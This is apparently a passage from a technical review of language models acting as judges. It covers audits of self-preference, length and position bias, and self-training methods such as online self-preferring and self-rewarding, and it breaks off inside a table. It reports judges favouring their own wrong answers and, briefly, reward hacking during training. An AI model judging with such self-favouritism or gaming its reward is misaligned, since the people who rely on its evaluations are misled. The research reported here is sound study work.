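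Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same relationship. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but the effect was unclear on the other dataset and for Llama 2.

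### Justified and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions had known answers and covered mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and programming. Models that answered more accurately chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right 96.6% of the time.

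Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time when only the other model had solved the problem. This rate tended to be higher for more accurate models, and the trend was clear in mathematics and factual knowledge. Chen, Wei and colleagues contrast the 86% with the 55% of all comparisons in which the model chose its own answer, but this exaggerates the bias because the 55% includes problems that both models solved, where a tie is the sensible verdict. Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing first, and models trained to reason at length chose them least often.

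The audits above did not test whether the judges would have treated another model's wrong answer any differently. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reran four earlier audits, including the two above, and added that control. For each question on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, it substituted another model's answer that was also wrong or inferior. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The benefit of written reasoning also became inconsistent.

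On the news summaries, the bias reversed, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favouring other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more than their own. This result undermines the 2024 finding, but it relies on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior and on fewer than 200 summaries per test.

The judges also differed widely around the 89.6% average. In the mathematics test, seven of the eleven ended up below zero, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% for each. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, though it had only 20 wrong answers.

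### Are larger models more biased or less?

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that stronger models have more harmful self-preference. It measures self-preference as the share of wins a judge gave its own answers minus the share a panel of three outside models gave those same answers. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs. When the competing answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the excess was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B.

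A judge that guesses would also appear to favour its own answers. It would pick them half the time however bad they were, so if the panel picked them 8% of the time, the measured bias would be 42 percentage points. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the answers released with *Beyond the Surface*, and their results suggest that the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was guessing. It gave its own inferior answers an average preference strength of 0.498 and other models' inferior answers 0.500. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers only 0.223, but that was 0.119 more than it gave to other models' inferior answers.

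Guessing may also explain part of the study's result on post-training. The excess for Llama-3.1-8B was 25.6 points before instruction tuning and 0.2 points after. Chen, Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that post-training doesn't make self-preference worse, but the excess may have fallen because tuning turned a poor judge into a competent one.

The pattern is clearest in the multiple-choice knowledge questions that Roytburg and colleagues tested. In the table, strength is how strongly, on average, the judge preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one. The last column is that strength minus the same measure for other models' wrong answers.

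| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Strength for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173 | 0.539 | +0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 111 | 0.528 | +0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 0.600 | +0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 0.676 | +0.171 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 0.620 | +0.193 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 210 | 0.187 | −0.126 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 145 | 0.355 | +0.003 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 109 | 0.468 | +0.073 |
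| Llama-3.3 70B | 58 | 0.654 | +0.233 |

The two 2025 studies therefore disagree largely because small models judge badly. A small judge often chooses its own inferior answer because it can't tell that the answer is worse. A larger judge produces fewer inferior answers, but it is more likely to favour them because they are its own. The Llama judges were an exception in the mathematics test, where they showed no favouritism at any size.

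### Disguising the author

If models favour their own answers because they recognise them, hiding the author should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with five models that answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. The models then judged each other's answers against their own. DeepSeek-V3, the most biased, gave itself 73% of the wins when it deserved 66%.

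The researchers had another model replace two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and were less likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Human raters found the altered answers as good as the originals. The alterations had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality can't explain most of the change.

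Disguising the answers more thoroughly had the opposite effect. When the judge first paraphrased the competing answer, so that both were in its own style, it chose its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng infer that when the judge can't tell the answers apart by style, it picks the one it agrees with.

They then swapped the explanations to put style and agreement in conflict, so that the rival's correct option came with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger models, but not the two weaker ones, became more likely to choose the correct option, which suggests that the stronger models favour their own way of explaining things even when it supports a conclusion they had rejected.

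Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that style affects the bias. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a single lively style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Some bias remained, which would be expected if the judge also favours answers it agrees with.

### Conflicting results from 2026

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in all eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to every question with the authorship hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 positions, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest, at 0.32.

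Comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give it avoids two common errors. The first is to attribute a high self-ranking entirely to bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also rated its answers the best, placing them about second on average, so its measured bias of 0.97 positions could hardly have been larger. The second is to rely on raw marks. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher, which can happen when a judge gives every answer low marks. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents that reviewed each other's research papers, where differences in overall severity mattered more than favouritism.

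Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the 200 questions tested both ways, so hiding names offers little protection. But the doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't establish whether a judge or the other seven judges were more accurate. A model might rank its own answer highly because that answer correctly includes something the others missed.

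*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human labels on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. In nine of the twelve combinations of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model by 5.2 to 11.0 points. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. The bias was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a second person reviewed the work, so some of the disagreement may reflect individual taste.

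Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no bias towards a model's own text when models decided whether to accept corrections. The models wrote texts under simple rules, such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. A program identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family decided on the same edit in a new conversation. Over 85 drafts, the models that had written them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%.

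That difference could easily be due to chance, and Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison also depends on how strict the outside model was. In all four families, the model that wrote the draft rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, but the outside models' rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they judged. Llama-3.3-70B appears 28 points more willing than outside models to accept corrections, mostly because the outside models judging its drafts were strict.

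Even so, the tasks differ enough that both results could be right. Ranking medical answers leaves much more room for taste than checking a text for commas, and Mikhailov and colleagues also found the most bias on the most subjective criteria. Guey and Bougault tested older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, while the control on multiple-choice questions showed the most favouritism in large ones. In Guey and Bougault's study, models judging their own drafts were also choosing between two versions that differed by one small edit, so a preference for their own style could hardly have affected the choice.

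### Longer answers

Judges often choose the longer answer, but so do people, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. An audit therefore has to compare judges with people on the same pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

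Length and content vary together in these pairs, so the figures don't show that length itself swayed the judges. The same applies to the medical answers. Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question, allowing for which model wrote them and where they appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length went with a rank 1.31 places better, but they had no human ranking to show how much of it the longer answers deserved. They also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) that separated length from content by pairing long answers with unrelated questions. Some judges still gave these answers high scores.

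### The first position

Position bias is easier to measure, because swapping the answers leaves their quality unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when they swapped the summaries, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Newer models are more consistent but still change some verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, where judges could also declare a tie, Gemini-2.5-Pro kept its verdict after the swap in 86.8% of cases, GPT-5 in 83.2% and Qwen2.5-7B in 31.1%. On average, judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%.

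A judge can also be inconsistent without favouring either position. Qwen3-32B favoured neither position on average, yet it kept its verdict only 68.1% of the time. Averaging over both orders does little for such a judge, because it has no consistent bias to cancel.

Auditors treat these unstable verdicts in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the two preference strengths, Chen, Wei and colleagues counted a direct contradiction as a tie, and Mahbub and Feng discarded the pair. Discarding would leave only 11% of Llama 2's comparisons, probably the easiest ones, so an audit that does this may make the judge look more decisive than it is. A developer who discards such pairs before training also loses data. Position bias also hampered the repeated training in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

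Swapping the order also does not correct a bias towards length or style. A judge that favours an answer because it is longer will favour it in either position, and the two verdicts will agree.

### When the model wrote both answers

None of these audits measured bias in the pairs that self-preferring uses, so we can only infer its effect there. A fixed bonus for the judge's own text would cancel out because both answers would get it, but not every bias is a fixed bonus.

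Chen, Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score for an answer as its quality plus a bias. The preference strength is σ of the difference between the two scores, so a bias that differs between the answers changes the strength. Suppose the first answer is better by 0.3, but the second is 200 words longer and the judge adds 0.2 for every 100 words. The difference becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the judge prefers the worse answer with a strength of about 0.52. Training on these preferences would teach the policy to write longer answers. Two samples from one model probably differ less in length than answers from two different models, which should weaken the effect in each pair. But even a weak preference for length could add up over many pairs, and the models trained in Zhai and colleagues' experiment did come to write longer answers.

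A model's bias towards its own style could have the same effect. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) found signs of this in self-refinement, where a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own text. Six models made their text more fluent and easier to understand, but their bias towards it grew, and their translations did not necessarily become more accurate. Larger models were less prone to this bias, and accurate outside feedback reduced it.

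Errors that the writer and the judge share are probably the most serious problem. If a model has learned something false, most of its answers will repeat it, and the judge will tend to reject the occasional correct answer. Large models tend to favour their own wrong answers. To the extent that they do so because they agree with the content, this bias will still affect the choice when the model has written both answers.

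Using a different judge may not remove these errors either. The five most accurate judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other more than with people, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict against the human label. Judges from the same family agreed about as often as judges from different families, and a majority vote of the five did no better than the best single judge. Many of the errors therefore seem common to language models in general when the standard is human preference. On questions with known answers, however, Lu and colleagues found larger gains from judges of other families.

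## A training experiment: Online Self-Preferring Language Models

Bias audits give only indirect evidence of how a judge's errors would affect a policy trained on its verdicts. In 2024, Zhai and colleagues trained such policies with a method they call online self-preferring (OSP). Most of their experiments used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to continue helpful dialogues from Anthropic's data and summarise Reddit posts from OpenAI's data. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model.

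### From a prompt to a set of pairs

Zhai and colleagues first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people preferred. A small model then usually needs preference augmentation, which is training on judging exercises made from human-labelled pairs. Without it, the model can't follow the judging instructions and does little better than guessing. Each exercise contains a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and a question about which is better. The correct reply is the letter of the human choice. The preferred answer is A in half of the exercises and B in the other half, so the model can't succeed by always naming the same letter.

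As Zhai and colleagues list the steps, they copy the policy before augmenting the judge, so the two may not start with identical weights. Training then repeats this loop:

1. The policy writes K answers to a prompt (7 in most experiments).
2. The judge compares each answer with a blank one. The probability it gives to the real answer becomes that answer's provisional score.
3. The algorithm ranks the answers by this score and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on.
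4. The judge compares the two answers in each pair and gives a preference strength.
5. An update moves the policy towards those strengths, and the updated policy answers the next prompt.

Zhai and colleagues call the second and third steps *ranked pairing*, which greatly reduces the number of calls to the judge. With 21 answers, the provisional scores take 21 calls. The ranking then yields ten pairs, leaving one answer in the middle without a partner. Judging these pairs takes ten more calls, for a total of 31, compared with 210 (21 × 20 / 2) for comparing every answer with every other. Asking in both orders to counter position bias doubles both totals.

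The pairing also gives the policy both clear and close comparisons. The top and bottom answers should differ most, while the two nearest the middle may be almost equally good. Training only on the best and worst answers would give one pair from the same 21 samples.

### Training on preference strength

Let p be the judge's preference strength for answer w over answer l. The policy has an implied preference strength of its own, q, which depends on how far training has changed the probabilities of the two answers. As before, π is the policy and π₀ the reference model, which is again the frozen starting model:

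q = σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] ).

The DPO loss for a pair is −log q. OSP replaces it with what Zhai and colleagues call the *soft-preference cross-entropy loss*:

−[ p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) ].

If the judge is certain, p is 1, the second term disappears, and the DPO loss remains. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the gradient shows that Zhai and colleagues intended it.)

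Both losses push the probability of w up and that of l down, but with different weights. Apart from a factor of β, the DPO weight is 1 − q and the OSP weight is p − q. Suppose the judge's strength p is 0.7 and the policy's strength q is 0.6. The DPO weight is then 0.4 and the OSP weight is 0.1. When q reaches 0.7, the OSP weight falls to zero, but the DPO weight is still 0.3. If q overshoots to 0.8, OSP pushes it back down. DPO would stop only at q = 1, which requires an infinitely large change in the ratio of the two probabilities. Zhai and colleagues argue that this makes DPO prone to overfitting.

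The two losses differ from the first update, when the policy still equals the reference model and q is 0.5. A pair with a strength of 0.55 then has a weight of 0.05 under OSP and 0.5 under DPO. If the judge's uncertain verdicts are the ones most often wrong, OSP reduces the effect of many errors.

Zhai and colleagues derive the loss from the goal of writing answers that are likely to beat other sampled answers, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. If w would beat a randomly sampled answer 80% of the time and l 40% of the time, their derivation gives a target strength of σ(0.8 − 0.4), or about 0.60. The difference between two probabilities is between −1 and 1, so the target is always between about 0.27 and 0.73.

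In practice, OSP uses the judge's direct comparison as the target, which can take any value from 0 to 1. A judge might easily prefer w with a strength of 0.9. To match that, the difference inside σ has to reach 2.2 instead of 0.4, so the policy moves more than five times as far for the same β. The derivation therefore doesn't justify OSP's loss, although the loss does follow from the Bradley–Terry model if the judge's probabilities reflect a difference between two rewards.

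Zhai and colleagues present independence from the Bradley–Terry model as an advantage, because people's preferences can be circular. Their judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a strength of 0.7. But the policy can't match these strengths, because its implied preferences come from one number per answer, and the three differences between those numbers always add up to zero. At best, it can treat the three answers as equal.

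β also determines how much the stopping point matters. Zhai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for dialogues with the full data. To reach an implied strength of 0.7, the log-probability of w relative to l would have to rise by about 847, which is hardly possible for answers of at most 512 tokens without badly damaging the model. In those runs, q must have stayed near 0.5, and the loss mainly gave clear preferences more weight than doubtful ones. For summaries they used a β of 0.02, which reduces the necessary rise to about 42, so the stopping point could have mattered.

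### What preference augmentation did for the judge

Zhai and colleagues trained TinyLlama on different amounts of the human data, then measured its judging accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs. They also trained ordinary reward models on the same amounts.

| Human-labelled data used | Judge, dialogues | Reward model, dialogues | Judge, summaries | Reward model, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
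| None | 45% | 41% | 52% | 44% |
| 2% | 57% | 53% | 62% | 57% |
| 10% | 61% | 56% | 67% | 60% |
| 50% | 66% | 62% | 71% | 65% |
| 100% | 70% | 62% | 71% | 70% |

A modest number of human comparisons can make a small model a much better judge. The first 2% of the data (1,525 examples for dialogues and 1,850 for summaries) raised the judge's accuracy by 12 points for dialogues and 10 for summaries. The other 98% added 13 and 9 points.

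The judge was 1 to 8 points more accurate than the reward model at every amount of data. Zhai and colleagues conclude that judges learn from fewer examples. But the judge was already 4 to 8 points ahead before either had seen any human comparisons, so the table shows an initial advantage more clearly than faster learning. The untrained reward model had no information about human preferences, so it should have scored about 50%, but it scored well below that. Chance or an incidental feature such as length must account for the gap, and may also explain the judge's 45%.

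### Much less human data, almost the same result

After training, other models scored the policies' answers. For dialogues, Zhai and colleagues used SteamSHP, a model trained to predict human preferences on the same dialogue collection and on Reddit discussions. For summaries, they used a reward model built on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over four runs. IPO is a variant of DPO that stops pushing two answers apart once they reach a set margin, which is the same for every pair.

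| Method | Human data | Dialogue score | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 100% | 0.919 | 1.93 |
| DPO | 100% | 0.896 | 2.24 |
| IPO | 100% | 0.925 | 2.44 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 100% | 0.932 | 2.78 |
| OSP | 100% | 0.958 | 2.97 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 2% | 0.924 | 1.82 |
| OSP | 2% | 0.955 | 3.01 |

OSP scored highest on both tasks. Surprisingly, cutting the human data to 2% (last row) barely changed the policy's scores, although it made the judge less accurate. On dialogues, the judge's accuracy fell from 70% to 57%, while the policy's score fell only from 0.958 to 0.955. On summaries, the judge's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%, and the policy's score rose slightly, by less than the variation between runs.

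A judge that is right 57% of the time can still improve a policy if its errors are not systematic. But this comparison changed more than the judge. On the dialogue task with 2% of the data, Zhai and colleagues found that the judge distinguished answers less clearly, and they raised β from 0.001 to 0.02 and the number of answers from 7 to 9. They also started from a model that had been fine-tuned on fewer preferred answers. The score therefore stayed stable across two systems that were configured differently, and the comparison may understate how much accuracy matters.

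Reinforcement learning with a reward model failed on summaries with 2% of the data, and its results varied widely between runs. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's accuracy, which they give as 53% in the text but 57% in their table. They probably copied the wrong number into the text, since 53% is the figure for dialogues. The higher figure weakens their explanation, because OSP did well on dialogues with a judge that was also right 57% of the time. Accuracy alone can't explain why only OSP worked, although the two results also come from different tasks.

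Zhai and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers directly. It preferred OSP's summaries to IPO's in 74 of 100 verdicts. For dialogues, they obtained 100 verdicts by showing GPT-4 the answers to 50 prompts in both orders. If they did the same for summaries, the sampling error on the 74% is about 6 points, which still leaves OSP clearly ahead.

The paper's examples suggest that GPT-4 rewarded relevant detail. In one, a user asks whether uuz, a Mongolian dish, is slow-cooked mutton. The DPO, IPO and reinforcement learning models all reply with advice on growing patchouli, a sign of how weak these small policies were. The OSP model says yes and adds a paragraph about garlic, noodles and the dish's popularity. GPT-4 praised the relevant details, but the user probably means buuz, which are steamed dumplings, so the OSP model has elaborated on a mistake.

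OSP also did better on new kinds of prompt. Zhai and colleagues trained judges and reward models on the dialogue data, then used them to train policies on questions from two Reddit forums, about baking and academia. With the reward model trained on all the dialogue data, the reward rose during training but quality, as measured by SteamSHP, declined, which is known as reward hacking. OSP showed no such decline. Both methods generalised better with 2% of the human data than with all of it, even though the smaller amount made the judge and the reward model less accurate on dialogues. Accuracy on the dialogue pairs was therefore a poor guide to how useful a judge would be on other prompts.

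### Changing one part at a time

Zhai and colleagues ran ablations on TinyLlama with 2% of the dialogue data, replacing one component of OSP at a time. When they converted the preference strengths into plain winners and losers and used the DPO loss, the score rose briefly and then fell while the loss kept decreasing. Both answers come from the same model and tend to be similar, so a large change in their relative probabilities is more likely to reflect overfitting than a real difference in quality. IPO avoided this decline, and the soft-preference loss did better still.

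This is the main evidence that preference strength helped, but it would be more convincing if Zhai and colleagues had stated which β they used for each loss. In the main comparison, they used the values recommended by DPO's inventors for DPO (0.1 for dialogues and 0.5 for summaries) but chose much smaller values for OSP. A smaller β allows the policy to move further from the reference model, which may explain some of OSP's lead in the main results.

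Pairing the answers at random also worked, though less well and less steadily than ranked pairing. It can work because the soft-preference loss gives the same result whichever answer comes first, with a strength of 0.3 for one answer equal to a strength of 0.7 for the other. When Zhai and colleagues trained only on the answer the judge rated highest, the policy levelled off at a lower score, which suggests that the policy normally learns from the rejected answers too. Another variant, which always treated an answer from the fine-tuning data as better than the policy's own, was ineffective because it pulled the policy back towards data it had already surpassed.

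Training on fresh answers from the current policy gave better results than training on answers from the starting model or on existing pairs from the human dataset with the judge's preference strengths attached. Zhai and colleagues suggest that fresh answers cover a wider range of possibilities. Fresh answers also contain the policy's current mistakes, which older ones may lack.

### Can a proficient model do without human comparisons?

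Zhai and colleagues claim that a model that already judges well enough can skip preference augmentation and improve itself. They tested this on summaries with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Without special training, it agreed with human labels on 67% of the test pairs. After OSP on 200 prompts, with 21 answers to each, GPT-4 preferred the new model's summaries to the starting model's 95% of the time.

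Before OSP, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on 20% of the summarisation prompts, paired with summaries people had preferred. This gave it roughly 18,500 examples, ten times as many as in TinyLlama's 2% runs. Their claim of improvement "without external supervision" therefore applies only to the judging, since the model had learned to write summaries partly from human preferences. The 67% figure also appears to be for Mistral before this fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned version did the judging.

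The paper's introduction describes the 95% as a win rate against the original model, but the results section shows that the opponent was the fine-tuned model. That model may have been easy to beat. One of its summaries reads "lost my skin gets tighter, more weight, not tummy tuck; still more to do." An instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model could probably have written something more coherent before it learned to imitate Reddit summaries. Part of the gain may therefore come from recovering an ability that the first fine-tuning had damaged. A comparison with the original model would have shown whether it did.

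OSP also learned more per prompt than an online version of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method. But from 21 answers to a prompt, OSP gets ten pairs, while the other method gets one. A comparison with equal numbers of pairs would better measure the value of preference strength.

The claim about proficiency depends on comparing Mistral with TinyLlama, which judged no better than chance without augmentation. These models differ in size, instruction tuning and the amount of fine-tuning before OSP, and Zhai and colleagues trained them with different learning rates and values of β. They also report no OSP run for TinyLlama without augmentation. They infer from its judging accuracy that it would fail, but their results make that inference uncertain, since a judge with 57% accuracy was good enough for dialogues and the untuned TinyLlama had 52% accuracy on summaries. A model may need some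 minimum accuracy to improve itself, but the experiment doesn't show what that minimum is.

Zhai and colleagues also did not show that their judges were accurate on the training pairs. Pairs of the policy's own answers are probably harder to judge than those in the human datasets, although ranked pairing makes some comparisons easier by matching the highest-ranked answers with the lowest-ranked.

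Length is another possible source of the gains. Zhai and colleagues observed that the judge favoured longer answers and that OSP models wrote more as a result, but they did not report lengths or adjust the scores for them. Ranked pairing could make this worse. If long answers beat a blank by more than short ones do, they will be paired with short ones, where a preference for length has the most influence. SteamSHP and GPT-4 may also prefer longer answers, in which case they would give the policy higher scores for the same fault.

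Human ratings from an earlier experiment are less dramatic but provide stronger evidence. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained a summariser using a judge the same size as the policy, people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was much larger. This suggests that a judge needn't be larger than the policy to be useful, though the experiment was not strict self-improvement.

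### Later tests of soft labels

There seems to be no published replication of OSP itself, but other researchers have tested its main ideas separately. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) examines a loss with the same form as OSP's, under the name "conservative DPO". The policy was PaLM 2 XS, and the preference strengths came from the larger PaLM 2 L, which compared each pair in both orders. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a task of planning everyday activities, plans from ordinary DPO beat GPT-4's 66% of the time, while plans from conservative DPO beat GPT-4's 36% of the time.

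The proposed explanation is that matching a preference strength is a different goal from writing the best answer. Suppose the reference model is ten times as likely to write the worse of two answers, and the judge prefers the better one with a strength of 0.7. If β is 1, the soft loss is minimized when the better answer's relative probability has risen by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The worse answer is then still more than four times as likely. DPO would keep raising the better answer's relative probability until it was the more likely of the two. In line with this explanation, the policies trained with the soft loss were the best on average at predicting which answer the judge would prefer, even though they wrote worse answers.

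*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* addresses this by multiplying the difference inside σ by 2p − 1. A pair with a strength of 0.5 then gets no weight and a clear preference gets nearly full weight, but whenever a pair has weight, the loss keeps pushing the policy, however strong the policy's own preference becomes. For a judge's strength of 0.7 and a policy's strength of 0.6, the weight is about 0.18, between OSP's 0.1 and DPO's 0.4. With this change, the policy's plans beat GPT-4's 72% of the time. PaLM 2 L both supplied the training labels and judged these comparisons, so the results show how well each loss trained the policy to satisfy that judge's preferences.

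These findings only partly contradict Zhai and colleagues' ablation. Most of the experiments behind them used a fixed set of pairs and a stronger judge, for which binary labels may have been good enough. In one online experiment that used the policy's own implied preferences as labels, plain DPO made the policy worse, while the geometric version improved it. Both studies therefore found that turning uncertain self-judgements into definite winners is harmful. They differ on whether the policy's preference should grow no stronger than the judge's, or whether the judge's preference strength should only determine how much each pair counts.

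*ResponseRank* (2025) gives a reason to expect only modest gains from preference strength. When human annotators marked their preferences as slight or clear, adding these labels to a reward model's training raised accuracy on a standard benchmark by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. However, such labels are noisy, and the method could use them only where comparable pairs had different labels, a limitation that doesn't apply to a model's probabilities.

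In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) report a closer parallel to the result with 2% of the human data. They trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters using DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of a larger collection. The model then labelled pairs of its own answers over three rounds. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, rose by 16.4 points, but by only 7.8 points (from 7.58% to 15.39%) after a correction for answer length.

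Kim and colleagues used the implied strength q as the judgement, comparing the current policy's probabilities for the two answers with those of the initial model, so their model never received a judging instruction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, had left open whether a policy could label data for itself like this. Kim and colleagues treated most of the labels as certain and softened only those the model was least confident about. This worked better than asking the model to judge, and better than a separate reward model. A few thousand human comparisons may therefore be enough for a model to start labelling its own answers, though the judge here changed from round to round.

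Some later methods keep only part of OSP's design. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) has a small model distribute its preference over a whole group of its own answers. It also adds one answer from a stronger teacher as a fixed point of comparison, on the grounds that signals from the small model alone are often unstable. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a baseline judge. This judge reads one answer at a time and decides whether it is correct, without giving a preference strength.

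### Varying only the judge's accuracy

Testing the claim about proficiency requires changing one model's judging accuracy while keeping everything else the same. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this while training Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely. The model labelled its own answers as good or bad, and GPT-5 provided the reference labels. Before training, the two agreed on 84.8% of answers. The researchers then reversed some of the model's correct labels at random, or corrected some of its wrong ones, and trained it for three rounds.

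With unaltered labels, the model's share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and correcting labels raised it to as much as 95.6%. At 80.6% agreement, the gain shrank to 0.3 points. The share fell by 6.1 points at about 76% agreement and by 13.3 points at 72.1%. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, began with 71.8% agreement on unaltered labels, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

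The experiment shows that a model can improve or deteriorate under the same training procedure depending only on the accuracy of its labels, which Zhai and colleagues had assumed but not tested. Its figures don't give a minimum accuracy for OSP, because OSP's 57% and this experiment's 72% measure different things. OSP's judge chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50%. In this experiment, about 90% of the first model's answers were already good, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time and provided no preferences.

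Zhu and colleagues also repeated the training with a frozen judge. At 72.1% agreement, the model lost about half a point in the first round, which was identical in both versions. Over the next two rounds, the model that continued to judge with its updated weights lost another 12.8 points, while the one with the frozen judge lost 0.1. Even at 17% agreement, the model with the frozen judge lost 6.0 points in the later rounds, compared with 48.8 for the one that judged with its updated weights. OSP's frozen judge may therefore partly explain why its policies did so well with inaccurate labels.

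## Repeated rounds in which the judge changes too

A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout training, but when the policy judges with its current weights, each update can change both the answers and the standard. Yuan and colleagues designed self-rewarding to take advantage of this. Judging an answer is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at judging. Its more accurate labels would then improve the next round of answers.

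Errors can build up in the same way. If the judge slightly prefers long answers, DPO makes the policy write longer ones. Because the judge and the policy share weights, the same update may also strengthen the judge's preference for length, and the next set of labels would then favour long answers even more.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses an answer's log-probability under the current policy as the reward. When β is 1, a fully successful round of training doubles the gap in log-probability between two answers. If the model is twice as likely to write answer A as answer B at the start, A becomes four times as likely as B after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three, whether or not A is correct. Any guarantee that such a loop ends in good answers must therefore assume that the model favours them at the start.

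### Llama 2 70B as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 judging examples. To make the judging examples, they used a model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers. It wrote a justification and a mark for each of a set of answers that people had ranked. They kept the judgements whose marks matched the human ranking. Many of the marks were 4 out of 5, so they discarded some of those judgements to keep the model from learning to give a 4 too often.

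The starting model then answered new prompts, graded its own answers and trained with DPO on 3,964 of the resulting pairs. The updated model produced 6,942 pairs for a second round. A different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model being trained to decide when to stop training.

The table shows how judging and answering changed. The first two measures compare the judge's rankings of human-written answers from Open Assistant with people's rankings of the same answers. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the evaluator.

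| Model | Judging accuracy | Rank correlation with people | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 65.1% | 0.253 | | |
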